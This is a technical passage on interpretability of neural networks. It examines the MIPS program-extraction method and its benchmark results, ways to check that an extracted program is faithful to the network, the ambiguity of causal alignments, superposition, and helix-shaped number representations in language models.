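The formula for the carry also has four clauses. MIPS then checks whether the function is symmetric, meaning that swapping its inputs never changes the result. A symmetric function depends only on how many of its inputs are 1. As that number goes from 0 to 3, the new digit is 0, 1, 0, 1 and the new carry is 0, 0, 1, 1. The carry is therefore 1 exactly when `b+c+d>1`, and the digit is 1 when the number of ones is odd, which is `b ^ c ^ d`. MIPS keeps the shortest correct formula for each variable and inserts it into a fixed template. Condensed, with each new digit going straight into the output list, the program is:

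```
def add(s, t):
    b, total = 0, []
    for c, d in zip(s, t):
        total.append(b ^ c ^ d)
        b = b+c+d > 1
    return total
```

Engineers know this algorithm as the ripple-carry adder. The carry moves forward through the lists, so each number is listed with its ones digit first. Given 6 as 0, 1, 1, 0 and 3 as 1, 1, 0, 0, the program carries a 1 out of the second and third positions and returns 1, 0, 0, 1, which is 9. The version MIPS generated always reads ten digits and drops the last carry, so 1,023 + 1 gives ten zeros. A formal proof confirmed that, within ten digits, the program is right for every pair of numbers.

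### Boolean formulas that stay long

Binary addition is a favorable case because both updates are symmetric. Only 16 of the 256 possible functions of three bits are symmetric, and only 32 of the 65,536 functions of four bits. For most other functions, MIPS can only use the full list of clauses.

One such task takes two bit strings and asks whether the number of positions where both have a 1 is odd so far. The program that Michaud and colleagues print for it has a four-clause update, which is equivalent to `a ^ (b and c)`. The six-case rule in their program for bitwise "and" could be written as:

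```
next_a = (c and d) or (not a and b and (c or d))
```

MIPS doesn't always write symmetric functions in their shortest form either. For the parity of the zeros seen so far, it returns `a+b==0 or a+b==2`, although `a == b` would do. These programs are correct, and ordinary logic simplification would shorten them without further analysis of the network. A long MIPS program is therefore weak evidence that the network's computation is complicated.

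### Linear formulas for integers

If a table maps integers to an integer, MIPS first tries a linear formula. It runs an ordinary linear regression, rounds the coefficients to whole numbers and removes any terms whose coefficient is 0. Rounding is safe if the lattice is right. If raising a variable by 1 moves the next state from one lattice point to another, the coefficient is the difference between two integers, so it must be an integer. A coefficient near 0.5 would suggest that the lattice is wrong.

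A linear fit can also correct a few mistakes in the table. Suppose a variable should copy an input that runs from 0 to 99, and two of the hundred entries are too high by 1. The errors change the slope by at most about 0.001 and the intercept by less than 0.1, so rounding restores the exact rule. MIPS benefits from this only if the table still passes its test for linearity despite the errors, and Michaud and colleagues don't say how strict that test is.

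Some of the linear programs describe simple physics. In the gravity task, the input at each step is a push, from which the task subtracts 1 for gravity. The result changes the velocity, the velocity changes the position, and the network must output the position. MIPS starts its variables at a = 72 and b = 513 and uses these rules (the output uses the new value of b):

```
next_a = a-x+1
next_b = -a+b+x+71
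y = b-513
```

The variables a and b encode velocity and position, the two quantities a physicist would choose. Following them through a few steps shows that a is 72 minus the velocity and b is 513 plus the position.

A second task replaces gravity with a spring that pulls the object back toward the origin. MIPS starts with a = 64 and b = 57:

```
next_a = a+b-x-57
next_b = -a+121
y = -a+64
```

Here a is 64 minus the current position, and b is 57 plus the previous position. No variable stores velocity, although it is the difference between the two positions. Both programs are correct, but someone looking for a "velocity variable" would find one only in the first.

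### The search for other integer formulas

For nonlinear functions, MIPS uses the brute-force solver from AI Feynman, an earlier symbolic regression program. The solver writes formulas in reverse Polish notation, where each operation comes after the values it acts on, so |a| − c becomes `aAc-`. According to Michaud and colleagues, the available symbols are the variables, some constants and ten operations. Four operations take two values: addition, subtraction, multiplication and remainder. The other six take one value: adding 1, subtracting 1, changing the sign, taking the absolute value, testing whether a number is zero, and applying a function H. The appendix doesn't define H, but it is presumably a step function that returns 1 for positive numbers and 0 otherwise.

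The solver tries every valid pattern of up to six symbols, filling each with every combination of variables, constants and operations. It tests each candidate on 100 data points and stops at the first that fits them all. If it finds none within its computing budget, MIPS inserts the placeholder formula `a`, and the program still runs but gives wrong answers.

With two variables and one constant, about 141,000 formulas fit within the six-symbol limit, and each extra symbol multiplies the number by about ten. The limit is small, but it allows `abs(b-a)`, which takes four symbols, and `(b+a)%3`, which takes five if 3 is among the constants.

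### The 62-task benchmark

Michaud and colleagues wrote the benchmark tasks by hand. Each task turns one or two lists of 10 or 20 integers into a new list. They discarded any task on which their recurrent networks failed to reach 100% accuracy, because they wanted to test how well algorithms can be extracted rather than learned. They also kept at most six tasks from any group of similar ones. The score is therefore a share of the tasks that small recurrent networks can learn perfectly, and Michaud and colleagues don't report how many tasks they discarded.

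MIPS solved 32 of the 62 tasks, producing a program with 100% accuracy for each. In January 2024, Michaud and colleagues gave the same tasks to GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's latest model, which solved 30. The table groups the tasks by family.

| Family | Tasks | MIPS | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running total, sums of the last 2 to 7 numbers | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| Current number, delayed copies, bit shift | 7 | 7 | 7 |
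| Bitwise operations | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Parity and related bit counts | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Absolute values and comparisons of the last two numbers | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Newtonian motion | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Binary addition | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Addition in bases 3 to 7 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Running addition modulo 3 to 8 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Running minimum and maximum | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Most frequent number so far | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Binary division by 3, 5 and 7 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
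| Other (palindromes, perfect squares, dithering and so on) | 8 | 0 | 4 |

MIPS's success depends heavily on the kind of formula. The journal version labels each task with the part of MIPS responsible for it. Linear regression solved 17 of its 18 tasks, Boolean regression 10 of 15, and the brute-force search 5 of 27. The other two tasks are labeled as ones MIPS isn't expected to solve. One of the five tasks solved by brute-force search, the difference between the last two numbers, also has a linear program, so the search was needed for at most four of the solved tasks: testing whether the last two numbers are equal, their absolute difference, the absolute value of the current number, and addition modulo 3. MIPS is therefore much better established for linear and Boolean programs than for integer programs in general.

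MIPS alone solved 13 tasks, GPT-4 Turbo alone solved 11, and neither solved another 19. These results are from early 2024 and don't describe current models.

The comparison is rough even for GPT-4 Turbo. The model received two lists of ten numbers per task, while each MIPS network trained on at least 40 million sequences. GPT-4 Turbo had three attempts at each task and needed one to succeed. Its code was supposed to test itself on numbers from the same two lists, so a wrong formula that happened to fit them might have counted as a success. It solved the sums of the last four, five, six and seven numbers but not those of the last two or three, probably more because of chance than difficulty. It did have the advantage of learning from large amounts of published code, and many of these tasks are standard exercises. Michaud and colleagues claim only that the two approaches complement each other.

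### Two diagnosed causes of failure

Michaud and colleagues name two main causes of failure. The first is the noise and non-linearity that spoiled the lookup table for the difference between absolute values. The search could easily express a program for this task, because the program only has to store each number's absolute value, keep the last one, and subtract.

The correct formula must match all 100 data points, so one wrong point is enough to reject it. If the 100 points are a random sample, the correct formula has a 37% chance of passing when 1% of entries are wrong and a 0.6% chance when 5% are wrong.

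One remedy would be to accept formulas that match, say, 98 of the 100 points, though this could discard as noise real rules that apply only rarely, such as a counter resetting when it reaches its maximum. An analyst could reduce this risk by checking whether the exceptions have something in common.

The second cause is continuous computation, which Michaud and colleagues blame for the failures at finding the most frequent number so far. They suggest adding floating-point variables to the programs. But for lists of 0s and 1s, the task doesn't require continuous variables. A program can keep one integer, the number of ones minus the number of zeros, and check its sign.

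MIPS's search for a small network may have prevented this solution. The search favors a simple output function g, so for this task it selected a linear g and a single hidden number. A linear g can't take the sign of a count, so the hidden number has to lie near the answer, 0 or 1, apart from scale and offset. The reported test loss corresponds to a typical distance of about 0.09 from the answer. The network therefore has to store all its information about the count in small deviations around two values, and the non-linear update, with 63 units, needn't space these deviations evenly. A network with a slightly more complicated output function could have stored the count as a plain integer.

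### Failures without a diagnosis

Apart from these four tasks and the two it wasn't expected to solve, MIPS failed on 24 tasks. Michaud and colleagues don't explain these failures individually, but they say that many of MIPS's failures were near misses. Their description of the method suggests more specific reasons for some of them.

In base 3, the new digit of a sum is `(b+c+d)%3`. In reverse Polish notation this is `bc+d+3%`, which has seven symbols, one more than the search allows. The formulas for bases 4 to 7 are just as long. The trained networks don't seem to be the problem, since those for bases 3, 4 and 5 had zero test loss, like the binary adder. Binary addition avoids the length limit because it can use Boolean regression, which can express any truth table, however long the formula. The new remainder in long division by 5, `(2*r+x)%5`, also takes seven symbols.

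The running minimum and maximum may have failed because the search lacks the right operation. The networks for both tasks had one hidden number and almost no test loss. With the available operations, the natural formula for a maximum is

$$a + H(x-a)\,(x-a),$$

which takes ten symbols. If "maximum" were itself one of the operations, the formula would take three. Michaud and colleagues chose tasks of this kind partly because they expected networks with ReLU units to learn them easily. The networks did learn them, but the search had no short way to write down the result.

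If these explanations are right, a somewhat longer search with one or two extra operations would solve several more tasks, and the failures are weak evidence about whether the hidden states were discrete. An analyst could test this by checking the lookup tables. If a table is correct but no formula was found to match it, the search probably caused the failure. Wrong entries in the table would suggest a problem with the lattice.

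Addition modulo 4 and above is harder to explain, because `(a+b)%4` is short enough as long as the constant is available. The appendix doesn't list the constants. The size of the networks offers another clue:

| Modulus | Hidden dimensions | Solved by MIPS |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | yes |
| 4 | 2 | no |
| 5 | 3 | no |
| 6 | 4 | no |
| 7 | 4 | no |
| 8 | 67 | no |

Only the network for modulus 3 had a single hidden dimension, so the others probably did not store the remainder as one plain integer. Liao, one of the co-authors, notes that networks trained on modular addition tend to represent numbers as points on a circle. Five, seven or eight evenly spaced points on a circle never fit a lattice exactly, so this representation would be a serious problem for lattice fitting. However, the circle could be at most one part of the hidden state, because these networks compute their output from the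 hidden state with a linear function, and no linear function of a circle's coordinates gives all the remainders correctly when there are four or more.

Linear regression failed only on the task of simulating motion in a magnetic field. At each step the field turns the velocity and stretches it by a factor of √2, so early inputs have the largest effects by the end. For linear networks, MIPS builds its lattice from the inputs' longest effect vectors. If the hidden state holds the positions and velocities directly, the four longest vectors over ten steps generate only one in 256 of the true lattice points. The three Newtonian tasks that MIPS solved involve no such stretching. The stretching is a plausible cause of the failure, but the network's actual coordinates could change which vectors are longest.

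The strangest failure is on one of the easiest tasks, which asks whether the number of bits seen so far is odd. The values of the bits don't matter, so the output simply alternates between 1 and 0. The network had a single hidden number, a linear update and a test loss of zero, and the whole program could be:

```
a = 1 - a
```

The formula is short, the network is exact, and two states are enough. The failure is therefore more likely due to a bug or an unhandled special case, perhaps an update that ignores its input, than to a limit of the approach.

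## Checking that the variables are the network's own

Michaud and colleagues counted a task as solved when the program from MIPS gave the right answer every time. A program written by hand could also meet this standard, which measures correctness rather than fidelity. A program is faithful if it agrees with the network, including where the network is wrong. A program can be correct without being faithful because rounding removes the network's small errors.

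Suppose a network answers yes-or-no questions and is right 97% of the time. The table compares three programs someone might use to describe it.

| Program | Accuracy on the task | Agreement with the network | Agreement where the network is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 100% | 97% | 0% |
| Wrong on an unrelated 3% of inputs | 97% | 94% | 3% |
| Wrong on the same inputs as the network | 97% | 100% | 100% |

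Only the third program describes the network, but all three have nearly the same overall agreement figures because they are all right most of the time.

In *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025) count MIPS among the methods that look for a program sufficient for a network's behavior without relating it to the network's internal mechanisms. This is a little harsh, since MIPS fits its formulas to tables of hidden states and not only to outputs. But Michaud and colleagues report no experiment that changed a hidden state to test whether the network uses it as the program uses the corresponding variable.

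### Six checks

An analyst can run the following checks in order. The early ones take little effort, and each check can rule out something the previous ones missed.

1. Reconstruction error. Convert each hidden state to its code and back, and measure how far it has moved. A large error rules out the code. A small error doesn't show that the code is fine enough, since too coarse a lattice can also fit.
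2. Consistency of transitions. Look for states with the same code whose outputs or next codes conflict. One clear conflict rules out the partition, but a code that stores the whole input history would pass.
3. Task score with the codes put back. Replace the hidden state with its decoded version while the network runs. A lower score shows that rounding removed something the network needs. An unchanged score can hide rare failures, as it did with the Atari bottlenecks, and rounding at every step would even repair the drifting counter. It is therefore worth rounding only once per run as well, and comparing every later output with the original network's.
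4. Agreement on inputs the network gets wrong. This rules out a program that merely solves the task. It requires some mistakes to compare, and MIPS selects networks that made none on a test batch, so the analyst may have to look for them among unusual inputs.
5. Agreement on longer inputs. This rules out a match that holds only at the training length, as with the drifting counter.
6. Interchange interventions. Copy the part of the hidden state that supposedly holds one variable from one run into another, and see whether the network then behaves as the program would. This rules out variables that the analyst can't change separately inside the network.

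The first five checks can't distinguish two bases of the same lattice, so both the tangled program for the last five numbers and the plain one would pass them.

### Zero disagreements in 65,536 runs

Suppose an analyst compares a program with a network on 65,536 independent random sequences, the size of the test batch in MIPS, and finds no disagreement. If the true rate of disagreement were p, the chance of this result would be $(1-p)^{65{,}536}$. That chance is 0.05 when p ≈ 0.0046%, so the analyst can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.005%.

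MIPS requires only one of the five copies to pass, so a network could be selected by luck, but this loosens such a bound only slightly. With five equally good networks, the 95% bound on their error rate rises to 0.007%, and with two hundred it rises to 0.013%.

The choice of inputs matters much more. The bound covers only sequences drawn in the same way as the test batch. If the inputs are random twenty-bit strings, 94% of such batches don't contain the string of twenty ones, and a network could fail on it without affecting the result. The bound also doesn't apply to thirty-bit strings.

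### Copying one variable at a time

The binary adder can illustrate an interchange intervention. Suppose its hidden state is

$$h = a\,u + b\,v + w,$$

where a is the digit, b is the carry, and u, v and w are fixed vectors. In one run, the base, the network has just added 0 and 1, so the digit is 1, the carry is 0 and the hidden state is u + w. In another run, the source, it has just added 1 and 1, so the digit is 0, the carry is 1 and the hidden state is v + w. Copying only the carry from the source into the base produces u + v + w.

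According to the program, the current digit should still be 1. If the next two input bits are both 0, the copied carry should make the next digit 1, whereas the base run would have given 0. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such experiments in which the network's outputs match the program's.

The arrangement of the clusters can also help determine which variables the adder has. MIPS used the carry, rather than a bit for whether the digit and the carry differ, only because of program length. But the four clusters form a parallelogram. If its sides correspond to the digit and the carry, the two clusters where they agree are at opposite corners, so no linear coordinate of the plane can take one value when they agree and another when they differ. A linear interchange intervention would then work for the carry and fail for the alternative.

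Correlation is a poor substitute for this experiment. In a network with 20 hidden units, Grant and colleagues found two units whose activity closely followed a count. When they copied both units from one run into another, the network's behavior matched the first run's count in only 40% of trials. The failures showed no consistent pattern, such as being off by one.

### One network, two programs

Grant and colleagues trained networks on a task that resembles a test of number sense in people whose language lacks exact number words. The network reads 1 to 20 object tokens followed by a trigger, then must produce the same number of response tokens and an end marker. No token stands for a number, and training left out sequences with 4, 9, 14 and 17 objects.

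The task has three versions. The Multi-Object version has three kinds of object and a separate response token. The Single-Object version has one kind of object. In the Same-Object version, one token serves as both object and response, so the network can tell the two phases apart only by remembering the trigger. The recurrent networks were GRUs and LSTMs, which use gates to control what the hidden state keeps. Most had 128 hidden units, and all solved more than 99% of trials.

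Several programs would solve this task. The table gives the state of three of them after five objects and three responses.

| Program | Method | State |
|---|---|---|
| Up-Down | count up for objects and down for responses, stop at 0 | 2 |
| Up-Up | count objects and responses separately, stop when they are equal | 5 and 3 |
| Increment-Up | move from 0 to 20 in steps of 20 divided by the number of objects | 12, with steps of 4 |

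Each program also has a variable for the phase. The programs give the same outputs for every row, so ordinary tests can't distinguish them, but they imply different results after an intervention. Suppose the base run has seen three objects and given one response, and the source run is the one in the table. Copying the Up-Down count from the source run into the base run should leave two responses remaining. Copying the Up-Up object count should leave four, since 5 − 1 = 4. Copying the Up-Up response count should make the network stop immediately, since 3 − 3 = 0.

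To find the part of the hidden state to copy, Grant and colleagues used distributed alignment search, a method by Geiger and colleagues. It multiplies the hidden state by a matrix Q and swaps some of the resulting coordinates:

$$h_{\text{new}} = Q^{-1}\big((1-D)\,Q h_{\text{base}} + D\,Q h_{\text{source}}\big).$$

D selects the coordinates assigned to the variable. Gradient descent adjusts Q, but not the network, until the network's behavior after the swap matches the program's. The search used 10,000 interventions, and accuracy was measured on a separate set. A trial counted as correct only if the network was right on every later token that the program determines.

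In the original method Q is orthogonal, so it only rotates or reflects the space, and different variables must lie in perpendicular directions. Grant and colleagues also tried general invertible matrices with an offset, which they call linear alignment functions. Suppose the hidden state is (n + p, p), where n is a count and p is 0 or 1 for the phase. The base is (5, 0), which has a count of 5, and the source is (9, 1), which has a count of 8. A linear map can use n and p themselves as coordinates, so copying n from the source into the base gives the correct state, (8, 0). Copying the first of the two perpendicular coordinates instead gives (9, 0), where the count is one too high. The MIPS networks also usually stored integers in non-perpendicular directions, so a failed orthogonal alignment is weak evidence that a variable is missing.

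These are the accuracies for the main count in each of two programs:

| Network and task | Up-Down, orthogonal | Up-Up, orthogonal | Up-Down, linear | Up-Up, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU, Multi-Object | 94.6% | 48.1% | 99.1% | 91.7% |
| GRU, Single-Object | 90.8% | 60.6% | 99.5% | 98.4% |
| GRU, Same-Object | 37.0% | 25.0% | 99.1% | 97.4% |
| LSTM, Multi-Object | 99.3% | 54.2% | 99.3% | 98.5% |
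| LSTM, Single-Object | 98.9% | 40.9% | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| LSTM, Same-Object | 95.8% | 86.0% | 99.2% | 98.5% |

(The Up-Up columns are for the object count. Accuracies for the response count were lower with the orthogonal map in some rows but above 92% in every row with the linear one.)

With the orthogonal map, the Multi-Object networks fit Up-Down clearly better than Up-Up, and the Same-Object GRUs fit neither program. With the linear map, five of the six rows exceed 95% for both programs. Grant and colleagues suggest this is because the Up-Down count is the difference between the two Up-Up counts, which a linear map can compute.

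That can't be the whole explanation, because a count of 2 might come from 3 − 1 or from 5 − 3, and a network that stored only the difference couldn't respond correctly when someone replaces the object count. The high Up-Up accuracies therefore suggest that the networks also store the number of objects, m. If n is the number of responses still to come, then m − n is the number so far, and the pairs (m, n) and (m, m − n) determine each other. A network that stores m and n is thus both an Up-Down program with an extra memory and an Up-Up program, depending on the choice of coordinates, as in the earlier case of two bases for one lattice. If m and n lie in perpendicular directions, the Up-Up variables don't, which would explain why the orthogonal map favors Up-Down.

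If this is right, neither program is wrong. Up-Down is the smaller machine, and minimization would return it because the Up-Up states (5, 3) and (3, 1) lead to the same outputs from then on. But Up-Down omits something the network evidently stores.

Linear maps fit some programs better than others. Increment-Up reached only 72% on a Multi-Object GRU and 89% on a Same-Object GRU. Grant and colleagues had based the program partly on a plot of that Same-Object network's states, which moved along a line during the objects, jumped back at the trigger, and then moved in the same direction again at a speed that depended on the number of objects. Increment-Up still fitted worse than Up-Down, which looks nothing like the plot.

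Transformers solved the task without keeping a running count. In two-layer transformers, Grant and colleagues replaced the whole vector at one position after the first layer with a vector from another run. In the Multi-Object version, this left the model's behavior unchanged in 96% of trials, so the model wasn't relying on that vector to pass on a total. The transformers seem to add up the contributions of all earlier tokens again at every step, with objects counting +1 and responses −1. Copying these per-token values had the predicted effect in 80% of trials, and in 94% when filler tokens prevented the model from using position as a shortcut. A loop with a counter would therefore reproduce these models' outputs even though the models themselves have no counter.

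### Counts that are only approximately integers

An integer variable should work equally well at 3 and at 18. In the Multi-Object GRUs, intervention accuracy fell fairly smoothly as the numbers grew larger and as the source and base counts grew further apart. Grant and colleagues call such variables graded, or symbol-like. People show similar effects when they compare numbers.

The cause may lie partly in the data. Counting a row of twenty objects includes all the smaller counts, so both the network and the alignment search train on small numbers more often. A slightly inaccurate alignment would also make accuracy fall with distance. If the copied step is 3% too short, copying across a difference of 10 leaves an error of 0.3, which rounding removes, but a difference of 17 leaves an error of 0.51, which rounds to the wrong count. Falling accuracy therefore doesn't show that the network's own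 counts are unevenly spaced.

A plot of a 20-unit LSTM shows the variables more directly. Grant and colleagues restricted the count to a single linear coordinate, which reduced the accuracy to 83%. With each object, the network's state moved along that coordinate in a nearly whole-number step. It then moved one extra step at the trigger and back two steps at the first response, which left the correct remaining count. The phase coordinate also varied somewhat with the count. Rounding could turn the two coordinates into an integer and a bit, but a faithful program would have to include the extra step at the trigger.

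### Mappings that fit any program

The problem gets worse as the map becomes more flexible. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the analyst may use any invertible map, every algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with every network that solves it. Their theorem rests on five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
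2. Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
3. In every layer, some choice of activations leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough layers and units to place the algorithm's steps in order.
5. The network solves the task.

Roughly speaking, because the activations identify the input, a sufficiently complicated map can compute any variable of the algorithm from them. Copying that variable from another run usually creates a combination that no real input produces. The map can send this combination to any activations, including ones that make the network give the output the algorithm predicts, in which case the intervention succeeds because of the map.

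Experiments by Sutter and colleagues show that training can find such maps. In one task, models complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is Juana. The algorithm has one internal variable, which records the order of the names. They tested it on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. A nonlinear map reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on models with random weights, which can't do the task.

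In another experiment, a small network had to determine whether two pairs of inputs had the same relation, with the inputs equal in both pairs or unequal in both. With linear maps, the equality variables were easy to change in the early layers and much harder to change in the third. With nonlinear maps this difference disappeared, so the results no longer gave evidence about where the network stored the variables.

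One reply is to allow only linear maps. In the 410-million-parameter model, the linear map's accuracy rose during training along with the model's ability to do the task, while an eight-layer nonlinear map was nearly perfect from the start. The linear result therefore looks more like a fact about the model. But allowing only linear maps assumes that the model stores the variable linearly, which isn't always true. The linear map also sometimes scored higher than the model itself, as Sutter and colleagues note, so it must have been contributing some of the computation.

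Another reply is to prefer maps with short descriptions. The idea comes from work on probes, small models trained to read a property from a network's activations. Researchers there faced the same trade-off between accuracy and complexity. They measured how much information it took to describe a probe, or checked whether it could learn arbitrary labels equally well. Sutter and colleagues point out that this debate never produced an agreed rule, but differences in complexity can still be large enough to matter. A two-dimensional lattice takes only six numbers to describe, while the nonlinear maps Sutter and colleagues used were themselves neural networks.

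New inputs provide a stricter test. When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low. The theorem guarantees only that a perfect map exists for known inputs, not that anyone can learn one that works on others. For a counter, an analyst could fit the map on counts up to 12 and test it on counts from 13 to 20. The analyst can also repeat the search on an untrained network, since a high score there would show what the map can achieve when the network has learned nothing.

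Networks with a few tight clusters leave less room for such maps. The theorem applies only if every input remains distinguishable, but the parity network's hidden states merged until most of its input history was lost. A map could recover that history only by magnifying differences smaller than the noise. MIPS allows any assignment of bits to clusters, however nonlinear, but there are only 24 assignments for four clusters. Tests on new inputs matter more for a quantized bottleneck, because its encoder is itself a flexible network.

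### How many explanations fit

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the explanations that fit very small networks. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each on "exclusive or", the update rule for running parity. They then took two different arrangements of logic gates that compute this function and searched the network for units that behaved like each gate under interchange interventions. They found 159 perfect alignments, including some for each arrangement.

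They also worked in the other direction, starting with parts of the network, and found 85 subnetworks that each computed the function perfectly on its own. On average, each subnetwork could be consistently read as a set of logic gates in about 536 ways.

As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of alignments rose from 8 to 3,700, and the median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one alignment, and none had exactly one reading. Training a network on several functions at once reduced these numbers, at least up to four functions.

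Preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate. Méloux and colleagues also question whether one extra gate is a good reason to dismiss a completely different explanation. The same doubt applies to how MIPS chooses between labelings.

Much of this ambiguity doesn't affect the variables that a recurrent network carries between steps. Someone who extracts the line `a = a ^ b` claims that the hidden state holds a parity bit. That claim is compatible with hundreds of readings of the gates inside the update function, because it doesn't specify which gates compute the next bit. The remaining ambiguity is about which variables to choose, as with Up-Down and Up-Up.

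Méloux and colleagues discuss whether an explanation needs to be unique. On a pragmatic view, an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict and control the network. Either counting program would be enough for someone who only wants to change how many responses an LSTM gives. If uniqueness matters, they suggest stricter criteria, such as accounting for all of the network's states and justifying whatever the explanation leaves out. The description would then have to include the object count, even though Up-Down does not use it. They also favor testing an explanation against several criteria at once, because one that passes many different tests is more trustworthy.

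### What the Dafny proof establishes

Michaud and colleagues proved the binary adder correct in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover. They first converted the Python program to Dafny, replacing 1 and 0 with true and false. Then they specified that the result should equal what you get by converting the two input lists to ten-bit numbers, adding these, and converting the sum back to a list.

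The main step is a statement about the carry that holds at the start of each pass through the loop. From the second position on, the carry is 1 exactly when the two input bits at the previous position were both 1, or when they differed and the output digit there was 0. Two 1s always produce a carry. If the bits differed, the output digit was 0 exactly when the old carry was 1, so the carry stays the same. Dafny checked that every pass through the loop preserves this statement and that the final list matches the required sum.

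The proof covers all 1,048,576 pairs of ten-bit numbers. The adder drops the last carry, which the proof allows because ten-bit addition in Dafny drops it too. Michaud and colleagues write that the adder correctly adds "*any* binary numbers", but the proof covers only lists of length ten. The rule for the carry is the same at every position, so a proof for all lengths is probably possible.

The proof covers only the converted program. It would be just as valid if the network made mistakes, or if a person had written the program without training a network. To extend the guarantee to the network's outputs, someone could run the network on all of the roughly one million pairs of ten-bit numbers, which would take little compute because each run is short. A test batch of 65,536 covers about 6% of them. Even if every output were correct, only an intervention on the hidden state could test whether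 the network has a separate carry bit.

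## What is lost when the representation is continuous or superposed

Fitting a lattice or a codebook produces discrete values for almost any set of hidden states. If the network stores its information in overlapping directions, along a curve, as probabilities or at several scales, those values can leave out much of what the network uses, in some cases even when the fit looks perfect.

### Three bits in a plane

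Take the earlier example of three bits, a, b and c, stored in a plane along unit vectors $v_a$, $v_b$ and $v_c$ that point 120 degrees apart. Since $v_c = -v_a - v_b$, the hidden state is

$$h = a\,v_a + b\,v_b + c\,v_c = (a-c)\,v_a + (b-c)\,v_b.$$

Both coefficients are whole numbers, so every hidden state lies exactly on a lattice.

| a, b, c | p = a − c | q = b − c |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
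| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 0, 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 0, 1, 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |

The eight combinations of the three bits give only seven points, the corners and center of a regular hexagon, because 000 and 111 become the same state. A lattice fit to these points has zero error, but neither of the integers it returns, p and q, is one of the original bits.

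The network, not the rounding, merged 000 and 111. Its next state and output depend only on h and the input, so it can't treat the two differently. The consistency test therefore passes, and the extracted program is faithful to the network. If the task requires different answers for 000 and 111, the only sign of the problem is that the network and the program make the same mistake.

The fit is responsible for the loss of the bits as separate variables. If 111 never occurs, p and q still determine all three bits: a is on when 2p > q, b when 2q > p, and c when p + q < 0. But setting c to 1, a single assignment in the original program, becomes:

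```
if p + q >= 0:
    p, q = p - 1, q - 1
```

The fit gives the analyst no reason to look for three bits. MIPS would not try to label the seven clusters as bits, because seven isn't a power of two.

A codebook has a different problem with the same points. The six corners lie in different directions, so each can have its own code. The center is the zero vector, which has no direction, so its cosine similarity with every code is undefined. Unless the network adds a constant to its hidden states, noise would determine which code the state 000 receives. Giving each bit its own code and always activating two codes works for 110 but fails for 100, which gets a second code even though only one bit is on.

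The triangle is also unusually easy to fit with a lattice. If five bits are stored along the directions of a regular pentagon, the 32 combinations give 31 distinct points, and no lattice contains them all. Whole-number combinations of those directions can come arbitrarily close together, so either the lattice fit would leave a large error or its spacing would keep shrinking.

### When networks store features this way

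Both shapes appear in trained networks. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to compress a list of features x into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b).$$

Each feature was zero with a set probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. In one example, the network had two dimensions for five features of unequal importance. When the features were always active, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each was zero 80% of the time, it stored four features as two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon.

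For three equally important and equally sparse features in a plane, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle. It loses one direction, (1, 1, 1), which matters least when all three features are rarely on together. Elhage and colleagues measure each feature's share of a dimension by dividing its squared length by the sum of all the features' squared overlaps with its direction, including its own. Each feature in the triangle has a share of 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼), or two thirds.

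A test batch can easily miss the case where all three bits are on. If each bit is independently on 2% of the time, 59% of samples of 65,536 states will not contain that case.

The variables in the MIPS benchmark are seldom that sparse. When a network adds random binary numbers, for instance, the carry is on about half the time. The toy model suggests that such variables should get their own dimensions, which fits Michaud and colleagues' finding that their networks usually stored n integers in n dimensions. Large language models are a less favorable case because many of the things they represent, such as a particular person, rarely come up. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports that in toy models with 1,000 features, more frequent features were better represented, and that weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, changed the degree of superposition.

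The features in these toy models also vary continuously, so their hidden states spread over the plane instead of forming seven distinct points. Clustering would divide that spread into arbitrary pieces.

### Numbers on circles

Some language models store even whole numbers in a form that doesn't fit a lattice. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three models with six to eight billion parameters on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J answered 80.5% correctly, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%. In all three, the hidden state for a number a was close to a linear function of a itself and of

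$$\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi a}{T}\right), \quad \sin\!\left(\frac{2\pi a}{T}\right) \qquad \text{for } T = 2, 5, 10 \text{ and } 100.$$

Each period T places the number on a circle, like the hand of a clock with T hours. Together with the linear term, the circles form a generalized helix. The circle with T = 10 gives the last digit, and the circle with T = 2 shows whether the number is odd.

Adding two numbers then means adding their angles. For 7 + 8, the angles on the ten-hour circle are 252 and 288 degrees. They add up to 540 degrees, which is the same as 180, the position of 5. On the hundred-hour circle, 25.2 and 28.8 degrees add up to 54, the position of 15. Neighboring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on the hundred-hour circle but 36 degrees apart on the ten-hour circle, so a rough reading of the hundred-hour circle and a reading of the ten-hour circle are enough to identify the answer.

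To test whether GPT-J uses this structure, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran the model on a sum with a different first number, replaced the hidden state at that number with the fitted helix for the correct number, and measured how much the score of the correct answer rose. They repeated the test with other nine-dimensional descriptions and with other tasks. The table gives the largest effect at any layer.

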